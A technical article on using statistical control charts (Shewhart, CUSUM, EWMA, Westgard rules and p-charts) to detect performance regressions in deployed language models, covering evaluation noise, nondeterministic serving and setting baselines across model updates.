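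Their most useful point for a model's owner may be that an alarm can count as false even when something has changed. The usual definition covers only alarms when nothing has changed. But if a one-SD shift is too small to matter, the alarms that 7.7% of measurements set off after such a shift also waste effort.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

A Shewhart chart tests only the latest point. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) identifies this as the chart's limitation for monitoring medical AI and describes two alternatives, the CUSUM and the EWMA, which combine the latest point with evidence from earlier ones.

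A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up deviations from the baseline. For detecting falls, it starts at C₀ = 0 and updates after each point:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ − k)

Here zᵢ is the point's distance from the baseline mean in SDs, and k is an allowance subtracted each time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The chart gives an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, is used to detect rises.

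The usual choice for k is half the fall that the team wants to catch. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio above, exp(−δz − δ²/2), is δ(−z − δ/2), so with k = δ/2 each step of the CUSUM adds the evidence for a fall of δ, up to a constant factor. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, this choice also gives the shortest average run length for a shift of that size among all charts with the same average run length between false alarms.

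An EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart plots a running average that gives old points less and less weight:

Eᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)Eᵢ₋₁, starting from E₀ = μ

Here xᵢ is the new score, μ is the baseline mean and λ is the weight on the newest point. With baseline SD σ, the limits are μ ± Lσ√{[λ/(2 − λ)][1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ]}, which widen over the first few points and then level off. A smaller λ gives older scores more weight, and at λ = 1 the chart is a Shewhart chart.

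The invented series below has one score per check. The baseline is 80% with an SD of one point, and after check 3 the true level falls by about 1.4 points. The CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the EWMA uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

| Check | Score (%) | CUSUM for falls | EWMA (%) | Lower EWMA limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 0 | 80.08 | 79.41 |
| 2 | 79.7 | 0 | 80.00 | 79.25 |
| 3 | 80.2 | 0 | 80.04 | 79.16 |
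| 4 | 78.4 | 1.1 | 79.71 | 79.11 |
| 5 | 79.1 | 1.5 | 79.59 | 79.07 |
| 6 | 78.2 | 2.8 | 79.31 | 79.05 |
| 7 | 79.3 | 3.0 | 79.31 | 79.04 |
| 8 | 77.7 | 4.8 | 78.99 (alarm) | 79.03 |
| 9 | 78.8 | 5.5 (alarm) | 78.95 (alarm) | 79.03 |

No score is three SDs low, and none of Westgard's five rejection rules gives an alarm. The EWMA crosses its limit at check 8 and the CUSUM at check 9. The CUSUM also shows roughly when the scores fell and by how much. It rose above zero at check 4, and its estimate of the new level is μ − σk − σC/n, where C is the CUSUM's value and n is the number of checks from check 4 onward. Here the estimate is 80 − 0.5 − 5.5/6, or 78.6%.

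A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives average run lengths for these charts. It expresses drops in standard deviations of the value plotted on the chart.

| Fall | Shewhart, 3 SD limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 SD | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 SD | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
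| 3 SD | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A CUSUM detects a one-SD fall after about 10 points on average, compared with 44 for a Shewhart chart, and it raises fewer false alarms. Detection times vary widely, so the Shewhart chart would still not have detected about one such fall in ten after 100 points.

Starting a CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero makes it more sensitive just after a restart. According to the same chapter, this head start shortens the average run length for a one-SD shift from 10.4 points to 6.35, while the time between false alarms drops only from 465 points to 430. It would suit the checks that follow an update or a rollback. All of these figures assume the shift is there from the first point. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that some charts do well on this measure but poorly when the shift comes later, so it helps to test a chart on both early and late shifts.

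### Is the comparison fair to Westgard's rules?

Poh, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Moving average algorithms outperform Westgard rules*, used simulations to compare three kinds of moving average with the 1_3s and 2_2s rules. The moving averages detected systematic errors better, and every method had a false-positive rate below 0.5%. Westgard (2021), in *Misleading Comparisons, Minimal Review, Mars Moving Average Paper*, replied that averages of 5, 10 or 20 results would naturally beat rules that use one or two, and that the study had left out the 4_1s and 10x rules. *Letter to the Editor* (2022), answering a similar complaint from other critics, called the complaint a misunderstanding of "block size", the number of results in each average.

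A moving average of 20 results doesn't need 20 new measurements per run, because it can reuse earlier ones. The 4_1s and 10x rules also reuse earlier results, so a fair test should include them.

Linnet (2006), in *The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) rule*, compared the rules more evenly by setting their false rejection rates equal. With one measurement, an EWMA detected a two-SD error 30% of the time, compared with about 15% for 1_3s. With four measurements, it detected a one-SD error 40% of the time, twice as often as 1_3s/2_2s/R_4s/4_1s. Much of the gain with four measurements probably comes from averaging within the run, because a plain chart of the average would detect the same error about 35% of the time at the same false rejection rate of 1.7%.

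Evidence from working laboratories is harder to interpret. *Evaluation of a Six Sigma‐Based Dynamic Quality Control Strategy for Hematology Analysis* reviewed past platelet-count alarms from three centres. It reports a sensitivity of 89.5% for alarms that a moving average raised and a Westgard rule then confirmed, compared with 68.4% for Westgard rules alone. But every confirmed alarm requires a Westgard alarm, so on the same events, confirmed alarms couldn't catch more errors than the Westgard rules do. The difference must come partly from how the study grouped the events, so we can't use it to measure how much the moving average added.

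### The case for simple rules

Simple rules work about as well as more complex ones when only large drops matter. A Shewhart chart takes an average of 2.0 plotted points to detect a three-SD shift, and a CUSUM takes 2.6. Westgard QC's *Q & A* advises that a "6 Sigma" test, one whose allowable error is six SDs, needs only three-SD limits and two or three controls. Laboratories usually subtract 1.65 SDs for random variation, which leaves 4.35 SDs as the smallest shift that such a test must catch. The 1_3s rule detects a shift of that size 99% of the time at N = 2. A company that can tolerate a four-point drop in scores with an SD of one point therefore does not need a CUSUM.

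Shewhart charts are also better for temporary problems. If a serving fault lowers the score at one check and is gone by the next, a CUSUM or EWMA chart dilutes the bad score with good ones. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend Shewhart charts for brief changes and outliers, and support running one alongside a CUSUM or EWMA chart.

Accumulating charts are also more sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the team sets the baseline mean half an SD too high, a CUSUM gives a false alarm of a drop after 38 points on average, while a Shewhart chart takes 155.

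*New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) attributes the limited adoption of CUSUM and EWMA charts to how hard they are to use. This seems a weaker reason now that software can do the arithmetic, but someone still has to choose k, h or λ, and explain to colleagues why the chart gave an alarm when that day's score looked ordinary.

### What this means in percentage points

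The table shows the smallest drop that each rule detects at least 90% of the time in the first run, assuming that a model's score has an SD of one percentage point, all of it from independent variation between passes. Real scores may not behave this way.

| Rule | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1_3s | 3.5 points | 3.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Multirule suited to N | 3.1 points | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
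| Average, three-SD limits | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Average, 1% false rejections | 2.7 points | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |

The multirules at N = 3 and N = 4 can detect a drop of 2.3 points, with a false rejection rate of about 2%. The detectable drops all scale with the SD, so they would be half as large for a score with an SD of half a point.

A single run of two to four passes can't reliably detect a one-point fall, because a three-SD chart of the average would need 19 passes to detect it 90% of the time. If the fall lasts and the team checks weekly, a Shewhart chart takes about 44 weeks on average to detect it with one pass per check, and about six weeks if it plots the average of four. A CUSUM takes about ten weeks with one pass and four weeks with the average of four, so its advantage over the Shewhart chart is much smaller with four passes.

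Westgard accepts a detection rate of perhaps 50% for very stable systems that seldom have problems. A team with such a system could use a three-SD chart with four passes per run, which would catch a 1.5-point fall half the time. When even the most sensitive practical rules aren't good enough, Westgard advises laboratories to get a better measurement method. For a deployed model, that would mean an evaluation whose score varies less from pass to pass.

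## Do repeated evaluation runs behave like laboratory control measurements?

The error rates calculated so far assume that measurements are independent and normally distributed, with a known SD. Evaluation scores can violate all three assumptions. The most serious mistake is to estimate the SD from passes made minutes apart, because limits based on that estimate can give a false alarm in almost one run in five.

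Laboratories have some grounds for these assumptions. Westgard's *Good Laboratory Practices for Statistical QC, Part II* (2006) lists what statistical quality control requires: a control material that stays stable for a long time, variation that comes mainly from the measurement rather than the material, and normally distributed errors. A fixed set of questions meets the first requirement because text doesn't deteriorate. Whether it meets the other two depends on where the variation in its scores comes from.

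### Where the variation comes from

A score can vary for four reasons, and they don't all show up in the same comparison. The table assumes every pass uses the same questions.

| Source of variation | Differs between passes minutes apart? | Differs between runs on different days? |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions the evaluation contains | No | No |
| Random sampling of the model's answers | Yes | Yes |
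| Numerical differences in the serving system | Partly | Yes |
| Conditions that change over time, such as server load | Hardly | Yes |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently across runs. Rerunning a fixed set of questions can't reveal data noise. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the gap could easily reverse on another 100 questions, even if both models always give the same answer to the same question.

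A chart on a fixed question set therefore monitors the model's performance only on those questions. This is acceptable for detecting a change, but the chart can miss harm elsewhere, as the control samples did in the Nanjing creatinine case.

### Fixed questions and newly drawn questions

Suppose an evaluation has n questions and the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. If the answers are independent and every pass uses the same questions, the score from one pass has

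SD (same questions) = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

If each pass instead draws n new questions from a large pool, and the average probability of a correct answer is p̄, then

SD (new questions) = √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

The second formula is the binomial one that Shewhart used for telephone parts. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the accuracy of a single model, treating the questions as independent draws from a wider population. Its SD is always at least as large as the first formula's, because p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) plus the variance of the pᵢ. That variance term is the data noise, which a fixed question set removes from the chart.

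If a model always gets 350 of 500 questions right, always gets 50 wrong, and gets the other 100 right half the time, its mean score is 80%. Only its results on those 100 questions vary, so the standard deviation across reruns is √(100 × 0.25)/500, or 1.0 point. The binomial formula gives √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points.

A team that used the binomial SD for this fixed set would put its lower three-SD limit 5.4 points below the mean instead of 3.0. With one pass per check, it would detect a three-point fall about 1% of the time instead of 50%. False alarms would almost disappear, so the team might think the chart was working well.

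The split in this example is realistic for some benchmarks. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three recent GPT models 30 questions from each of 11 candidate benchmarks, ten times per question. They measured the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. This share was 7% for MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge), 27% for both GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and IFEval (instruction following), and 70% for a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems. Small models also get many questions consistently right or consistently wrong. In *Beyond the Mean*, Llama 3 answered 906 of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions wrongly in all ten attempts and 524 correctly in all ten.

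### How noisy are real scores?

The largest set of reruns comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested coding agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, on the 500 programming problems of SWE-Bench-Verified. They ran each configuration on the full set ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts across all configurations.

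The rerun SDs were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. One agent, built on the model Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% with an SD of 1.1 points, half of the 2.2 that the binomial formula gives. Another agent averaged 22.3% with an SD of 1.8, almost equal to its binomial figure of 1.9. No single correction factor would work for both agents, and an SD estimated from ten runs is uncertain by roughly a quarter.

SDs this large limit what two to four passes can detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports, from a power analysis of the same experiment, that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. These numbers fit a comparison of two versions with that many runs of each, an SD of 1.5 points, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. A chart with a well-established mean would need about half as many new runs, because only the new average would be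 noisy. Four passes would then be slightly too few to detect a two-point change and far too few to detect a one-point change.

Teams can estimate the rerun SD much better than by taking the SD of a few total scores. If K passes answer question i correctly a fraction p̂ᵢ of the time, the estimate is

SD² = (1/n²) Σ [K/(K − 1)] p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

With two passes, the sum is half the number of questions on which the two passes disagree. Wang simulated five passes over 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer. The variance estimate based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate made question by question. The first estimate has a relative error of about 70%, and the second about 3%. The 100 uncertain questions in the worked example are the same case.

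The question-level estimate assumes that the questions vary independently, so it misses anything that raises or lowers the scores of many answers together. If scores from different days vary much more than the estimate predicts, something is affecting whole runs.

### Why doesn't temperature zero remove the noise?

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses each one. At temperature zero, it always chooses the most probable token, so in principle every pass should be identical.

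In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, reruns at temperature zero varied at least as much as reruns at the usual settings. Changing the temperature also affected the scores themselves, with one agent averaging 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. A team that sets the temperature to zero only for monitoring may therefore be measuring a system quite different from the one its customers use.

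The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates the rest of the text from a different beginning.

According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order of the additions changes with the number of users' requests that a server processes together in a batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The same batch would give the same answers again, but a customer can't control who else is using the service. In a test described in the same article, 1,000 repeats of one prompt produced 80 different answers on standard serving software and a single answer on software modified to keep the order fixed.

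Differences in hardware and batch size can have a large effect on the scores of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups that should have been equivalent, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9 percentage points. Kübler and colleagues cite this figure as a reason to test such differences statistically.

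The 9-point figure is the SD across the 12 setups on AIME'24, a mathematics test with only 30 problems, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the SD would be 9.1 points, so the observed SD is about as large as independent answers could produce. Some setups may have shifted many answers together, or the SD may be high by chance, since it is estimated from only 12 scores. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's SD was 1.0 point and the other reasoning model's was 1.6. A company with a 500-question evaluation should expect serving noise closer to these two figures.

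Higher precision nearly removed the variation. With the 32-bit format FP32, the reasoning models' SD was zero on AIME'24 and 0.1 to 0.2 points on MATH500. But FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, and a company that rents a model through a provider usually can't choose it.

Averaging several randomly sampled passes also helps. On MATH500, four-pass averages in BF16 had an SD of 0.3 to 0.6 points across setups. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these numbers may not apply to the much larger models that companies deploy.

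Numerical noise does little harm to a control chart if it varies from pass to pass, because it then acts like ordinary sampling noise. It causes more trouble when all the passes in a run share the same setup and the next run gets a different one.

### Do scores change with the day and hour?

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, asked a fixed version of GPT-4o to solve the same physics task ten times every three hours, from August to October 2025. They graded 6,930 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no overall drift, but scores appeared to follow daily and weekly cycles. They estimated that these cycles made up about 20% of the variance and moved the average by 0.139 from peak to trough. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times in ways that reduce quality, although they did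 not observe the provider's servers.

The 20% estimate for the cycles' share of the variance is probably too high. A sine wave of amplitude A has a variance of A²/2, so the study's six cycles, with amplitudes of about 0.015 each, have a combined SD of about 0.026. Single answers had an SD of 0.26, so the average of ten answers has an SD of about 0.08 from sampling alone. By this calculation, the cycles account for about a tenth of the variance. The study also searched many frequencies, and some would cross a 95% significance threshold by chance unless the threshold was adjusted for the number searched.

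*Agents of Discovery* (2025) found less of a pattern. It ran agents based on GPT-4.1 on one task over five days, including a weekend. Replies came faster at the weekend, but the average results of the successful runs stayed relatively stable. Five days are too few to rule out a weekly cycle.

Neither study shows whether many different questions get harder at the same time, which matters most for a chart. If each question had its own cycle, the cycles would largely cancel out across 500 questions. If all 500 moved together with an SD of 0.026, they would add a day-to-day SD of 2.6 points to the total score, compared with 1.0 point from rerun noise in the worked example.

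Checks run at the same hour on the same weekday always fall at the same point in a daily or weekly cycle, so the cycle hardly affects the chart. The baseline has to come from that same time too, because one collected on quiet Sunday nights could make every Monday morning check look like a regression.

### What goes wrong when limits come from repeats made minutes apart

Suppose that every Monday a team does one run of four evaluation passes within ten minutes. Scores vary between the four passes with an SD of 1 point (the within-run SD). Conditions that all four passes share also move the whole run's scores up or down, with an SD of 1 point (the between-run SD).

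Averaging doesn't reduce the variation that the passes share, so the average of four has a variance of 1² + 1²/4 = 1.25 and an SD of 1.12 points. If the team looks only at the repeats, it will calculate an SD of 1/√4 = 0.5 for the average and set its limits 1.5 points from the mean. Those limits are only 1.34 true SDs away, so the average crosses them by chance in 18% of runs instead of 0.27%, a false alarm about every six weeks.

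If r is the between-run SD divided by the within-run SD, the false rejection rate is 2Φ(−3/√(1 + Nr²)).

| Passes per run (N) | No between-run variation | Between-run SD half the within-run SD | The two SDs equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 2.3% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 3.4% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 11% | 37% |

Extra passes make false alarms more frequent because they narrow the control limits without reducing the variation the passes share. Going from four passes to ten would double the false alarms.

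Shewhart's charts normally take their SD from small groups of measurements, which works if the groups are chosen well. Choosing them well is called rational subgrouping, which Zwetsloot and colleagues describe as collecting data so that an assignable cause adds variation between the groups but not within them. A factory might measure four parts made one after another, then four more an hour later. If the two groups differ by more than the variation within them would explain, the difference is worth investigating, because a tool may have worn down.

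The method fails if runs routinely differ for reasons that nobody intends to investigate. For example, few companies would look for a fault because their provider's servers were busier on Tuesday than on Monday. Such differences are part of the system's normal variation, so the control limits have to account for them. Zwetsloot and colleagues make the general point that taking more than one measurement doesn't by itself create a rational subgroup, and warn that a second component of variance can cause many misleading alarms.

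### Charting run averages with their own SD

The remedy is to treat each run's average as a single measurement. The team collects averages from a series of stable runs, calculates their SD directly, and sets the limits three of those SDs from the mean. In the example, the limits are then 3.4 points from the mean instead of 1.5, and the false rejection rate returns to 0.27%. The four separate scores can still show unusual scatter within a run.

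For setting a laboratory's control limits, Westgard recommends at least 20 measurements on separate days and warns that too small an SD leads to false rejections. Later data should also cover events such as recalibration and new reagent batches. It is harder to say how many runs a model's baseline needs, because updates keep interrupting it.

*Development and validation of a robust automated analysis* describes a laboratory that measured fatty acids in blood plasma. The laboratory set its control limits from the SD between 60 successive batches, then analysed 860 batches over 20 months. For the two fatty acids whose charts the paper discusses, no batch fell outside the limits. Exactly correct three-SD limits would have produced about two false alarms per chart by chance, so these limits may have been slightly wide.

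Control limits that include the variation between runs make the chart less sensitive. If the between-run SD is 1 point, the smallest drop that the average of four passes has a 90% chance of detecting in the first run rises from 2.1 to 4.8 points. Adding passes within the same ten minutes hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would only lower it to 4.3 points.

Making the four passes on four different days is more effective. If conditions on those days are independent, the SD of the average drops to 0.71 points, and the chart can detect a fall of 3.0 points. However, the team has to wait a few days before it can judge the run.

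Between-run variation also changes how often Westgard's rules give false alarms when a team applies them to separate passes, even if the SD is right. In the example, single passes collected on different days have an SD of 1.41 points. Two passes in the same run share half of that variance, so their correlation is 0.5. The 2_2s rule counts two low scores as separate evidence, although both may largely reflect the same between-run shift. At N = 2, both passes fall beyond the same two-SD limit in 0.81% of stable runs, compared with 0.10% if they were independent.

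If bad days tend to follow bad days, the run averages are also not independent. Rules that look back at earlier runs, and charts such as the CUSUM, will then give more false alarms. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, the usual remedy is to model how each score depends on earlier ones and chart the differences between the predicted and actual scores. A team with 20 weekly scores doesn't have enough data to do this well. It would do better to check its baseline for obvious stretches of high or low scores and, if it finds any, treat the look-back rules with caution.

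### When do scores stop looking normal?

The normal distribution approximates the spread of scores well when many questions are uncertain. In the 500-question example, the score is 350 correct answers plus the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. It falls outside the three-SD limits of 77% and 83% about 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. The rates differ slightly because the score can only move in steps of one question.

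The normal approximation is worse near the ceiling. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly. The SD is √(0.97 × 0.03/100), or 1.7 points, so the three-SD limits are 91.9% and 102.1%. No score can exceed the upper limit, so the chart can never signal an improvement. A score falls below the lower limit if the model gets at least nine questions wrong. The binomial probability of this is 0.32%, more than twice the 0.13% expected from a normal distribution, because the scores have a longer tail on the low side.

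A fixed set can have the opposite problem. If the model always answers 94 of the 100 questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the other six, its average is also 97%. The rerun SD is 1.2 points and the lower limit is 93.3%. Chance alone can never bring the score below 94%, so the false rejection rate is zero. A team can't determine from the average score alone which of these cases it has.

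Exact limits avoid the normal approximation. If the questions are independent and have the same chance of success, the team adds up the binomial probabilities from the lowest score upwards and stops before the total exceeds its chosen false-alarm rate. In the 97% example, the false-alarm rate is 0.32% for an alarm at 91 correct answers or fewer and 0.09% for an alarm at 90 or fewer. No limit gives exactly 0.13%, because the score changes in whole questions. For other skewed measurements, Zwetsloot and colleagues likewise recommend setting limits at chosen percentiles of the actual distribution.

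An easy evaluation remains uninformative even with better control limits. Xu and Wu chose their benchmarks to avoid questions that every model always gets right or always gets wrong, because such questions give no information about a change between versions. A company whose model scores 97% would often gain more from harder questions than from a more exact limit.

### p-charts and Laney's correction

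The standard chart for a proportion is the p-chart. It has limits at

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number of items in check i. Shewhart's telephone example used the same limits. A p-chart suits a company that grades a fresh sample of its model's real conversations each week, provided that the answers are independent and the mix of topics stays much the same.

Control limits calculated from the binomial formula suit a fixed question set badly. In the 500-question example, they would be almost twice as far from the mean as they should be for one pass. They can also be too narrow if conditions vary from day to day, because the formula leaves out variation that affects many answers at once.

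David Laney proposed a correction in 2002 that adjusts the limits to the variation in the data. It has three steps:

1. Express each baseline score as a distance from the mean in binomial SDs: zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/√(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ).
2. Take the average absolute difference between consecutive z values and divide it by 1.128. The result, σ_z, estimates the SD of the z values. The divisor is the average difference between two independent, normally distributed values with an SD of one.
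3. Multiply the distance from the mean to each p-chart limit by σ_z.

If the binomial formula is right, σ_z is close to 1. A larger value means the scores vary more than the formula predicts, and a smaller value means they vary less.

Suppose a company grades 500 new conversations each week and gets these invented scores over ten weeks: 81.2, 77.4, 80.6, 83.0, 78.2, 79.8, 82.6, 76.8, 80.0 and 80.4%. The mean is 80%, and the binomial SD is 1.8 points. Consecutive scores differ by 3.1 points on average, which gives an SD of 3.1/1.128, or about 2.8 points, and a σ_z of 1.54. The ordinary p-chart therefore has limits of 74.6% and 85.4%, while Laney's chart has wider limits of 71.7% and 88.3%.

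The correction can also narrow the limits. For the fixed set with a rerun SD of 1.0 point and no between-run variation, σ_z should be about 0.56, which brings the limits back to about 77% and 83%.

When every check has the same number of questions, Laney's chart is the same as an ordinary chart of single values with an SD estimated from consecutive differences. Zwetsloot and colleagues say this simpler chart works well for proportions if the variation between checks comes only from common causes and sampling error, a condition that also applies to Laney's correction. If the serving system had an intermittent fault during the baseline weeks, the calculation would include the fault in normal variation, and the wider limits would make it harder to detect later.

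## What baseline remains when the model keeps being updated?

Resetting the baseline after every update leaves only a few runs for setting each version's limits, and small losses can add up across versions without triggering an alarm. But if the baseline is never reset, the chart ends up comparing new scores with those of a model the team no longer runs. A workable compromise is to restart the mean with each version, carry over the SD where possible, and keep one reference fixed for longer than any version lasts.

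### What does an alarm mean after an update?

Control charts assume that a process stays at one mean unless something goes wrong, but a model update is meant to change the mean. Suppose an update lifts the model in the opening example from 80% to 84%, while the SD stays at one point. About 84% of single scores would then land above the upper limit of 83%. These alarms would be correct, but the team would learn nothing new from them. The lower limit would also become much less useful. If a serving fault later lowered the model's scores by four points, they would return to around 80%, and the chart would show the process as back in control.

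A low-score alarm is also not enough to decide whether to keep an update. A company may accept losing a point of accuracy for a model that costs half as much to run. The decision depends on how far the mean score has moved, how large a fall the company can tolerate and what the update offers in return. A paired test of the two versions usually suits this decision better than a control chart alarm.

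After an update, the chart's remaining use is to detect unannounced changes to the new version, which requires a new mean. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise against recalculating limits when the difference is too small to matter in practice. After a large update, the limits clearly need to be recalculated, but the new version has no past scores to calculate them from.

### How good is a baseline made from a few runs?

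Suppose the team has m earlier scores from the new version, with mean x̄ and estimated SD s. Each score is the value the chart plots for one run, which is the run's average if the team makes several passes. Assume the scores are independent and normally distributed with true SD σ, and that nothing changes before the next score, x.

The next score varies around the true mean with variance σ², and the estimated mean x̄ varies around it with variance σ²/m. The difference x − x̄ therefore has an SD of σ√(1 + 1/m). Because the team doesn't know σ, it uses s instead, and the ratio

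t = (x − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/m))

follows Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution has heavier tails than the normal, because s is sometimes much too small. The chart gives an alarm when x is more than 3s from x̄, which happens when t is beyond ±3√(m/(m + 1)).

With five earlier scores, that threshold is 2.74, and a t variable with four degrees of freedom falls beyond it 5.2% of the time. The table repeats this calculation for longer baselines. It also shows the false-alarm rate when the team already knows the SD and estimates only the mean, and the limit width needed to bring the next score's false-alarm rate back to 0.27%.

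| Earlier scores | False-alarm rate, mean and SD estimated | False-alarm rate, only the mean estimated | Limits needed for 0.27%, in estimated SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2% | 0.6% | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.3 |
| 15 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 3.8 |
| 20 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3.5 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.2 |

In 1952, Proschan and Savage used the same factor for charts of group averages in *Effect of Total Sample Size on Level of Significance*. They found that the false-alarm rate was still between 1% and 2% with a baseline of four groups of ten measurements. They calculated the SD for their limits from the variation within groups, which would be a mistake for a model whose scores also vary from day to day.

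A team that checks weekly needs almost five months to collect 20 scores. If it also updates the model every month, it gets only four or five scores from each version. With four scores, the false-alarm rate for the next one is 7.5%.

The middle columns of the table show that nearly all the excess false alarms come from estimating the SD. An update can move the mean without changing the spread, so the team can reduce these false alarms by pooling the SD across versions, using each run's deviation from its own version's mean. Six versions with four runs each give 6 × 3 = 18 degrees of freedom, nearly as many as 20 runs of a single version. With a pooled SD and four scores to estimate the current mean, the false-alarm rate drops from 7.5% to 1.5%.

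Pooling assumes that the versions are equally noisy. Bjarnason and colleagues found rerun SDs from 0.7 to 1.8 points among their coding agents, so a team that switches to a very different model should not rely on the old SD. Reusing it is safer after a prompt revision. The question-by-question estimate of rerun noise can help check the assumption of equal noise after only two passes, although it misses variation between days.

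### Why do charts with the same procedure behave so differently?

The percentages in the table are averages over all the baselines a team might have drawn, but a team draws only one and has to keep using it. An SD estimated from 20 scores is typically wrong by about 16%. If it is 16% too low and the mean is right, the limits are really 2.5 SDs from the mean, and the chart gives a false alarm about once in 84 checks. If it is 16% too high, false alarms come about once in 2,000 checks. Two teams with identical models and procedures could easily end up with these two charts.

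Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated how estimating the control limits affects run lengths. With exactly known limits, a chart of single values takes 370 points on average to give a false alarm. With limits estimated from 50 values, the average rises to about 1,100 because a few charts have very wide limits and run for thousands of points. Other charts give false alarms soon after they start. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also says that early false alarms can become more likely even as the average run length increases.

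A short baseline also slows detection. In Quesenberry's simulation, a chart with a baseline of 50 values took an average of 91 points to detect a one-SD shift, compared with 44 for a chart with known limits. For a three-SD shift, the averages were 2.3 and 2.0, so a short baseline does much less harm when only large falls matter.

Quesenberry recommended a baseline of at least 300 single values, and found that estimated limits performed essentially like known limits only with about 2,000 values. In 2015, Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues went further, concluding that no realistic baseline is large enough for a practitioner to be confident that a chart's average run length is close to the intended one. At one check a week, collecting 300 values would take almost six years, and few companies would still be running the same model by then.

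*On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) favours widening the limits until a team has, say, a 90% chance that its own chart's false-alarm rate is no higher than promised, rather than trying to get the rate right on average. For single, normally distributed scores, the standard way to calculate these limits is a tolerance interval. With 20 baseline scores and a promised rate of 0.27%, the limits are about 3.9 estimated SDs from the baseline mean.

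With so few scores, this guarantee makes the chart much less sensitive. If the estimates happen to be right, a chart with limits at 3.9 SDs detects a three-SD fall in one plotted point 18% of the time, compared with 50% with limits at three SDs. A team that can investigate alarms with little effort may do better to keep three-SD limits and expect extra false alarms while a baseline is new.

Self-starting charts are another compromise. They begin after a few scores and add each new score to the baseline unless it causes an alarm. Quesenberry's version can start from the third measurement and accounts exactly for the uncertainty in the estimates. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that such charts rest on strict assumptions that can be impossible to verify, and that their later performance depends on the early estimates. Another weakness for monitoring regressions is that a fall in scores that the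 first few checks miss becomes part of the baseline.

### How can losses accumulate without an alarm?

Suppose each of six updates lowers the model's true score by half a percentage point, taking it from 80% to 77%. If the team collects a new baseline after each update, that baseline already includes the latest loss. Each version then looks stable around its own mean, and the decline does not trigger an alarm.

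A more careful team would compare the first run after each update with the previous version's mean before resetting the baseline. Suppose the team knows the means exactly and plots the average of four independent passes, which has an SD of half a point. Each half-point loss is one SD of the plotted average, and a chart with three-SD limits detects it 2.3% of the time. The table compares this with a chart that keeps the original mean throughout.

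| After update | True level | Chance of an alarm against the previous version | Chance of an alarm against the original mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 3 | 78.5% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 4 | 78.0% | 2.3% | 84% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 2.3% | 98% |
| 6 | 77.0% | 2.3% | 99.9% |

Over all six updates, the team that compares each version only with its predecessor has a 13% chance of getting even one alarm.

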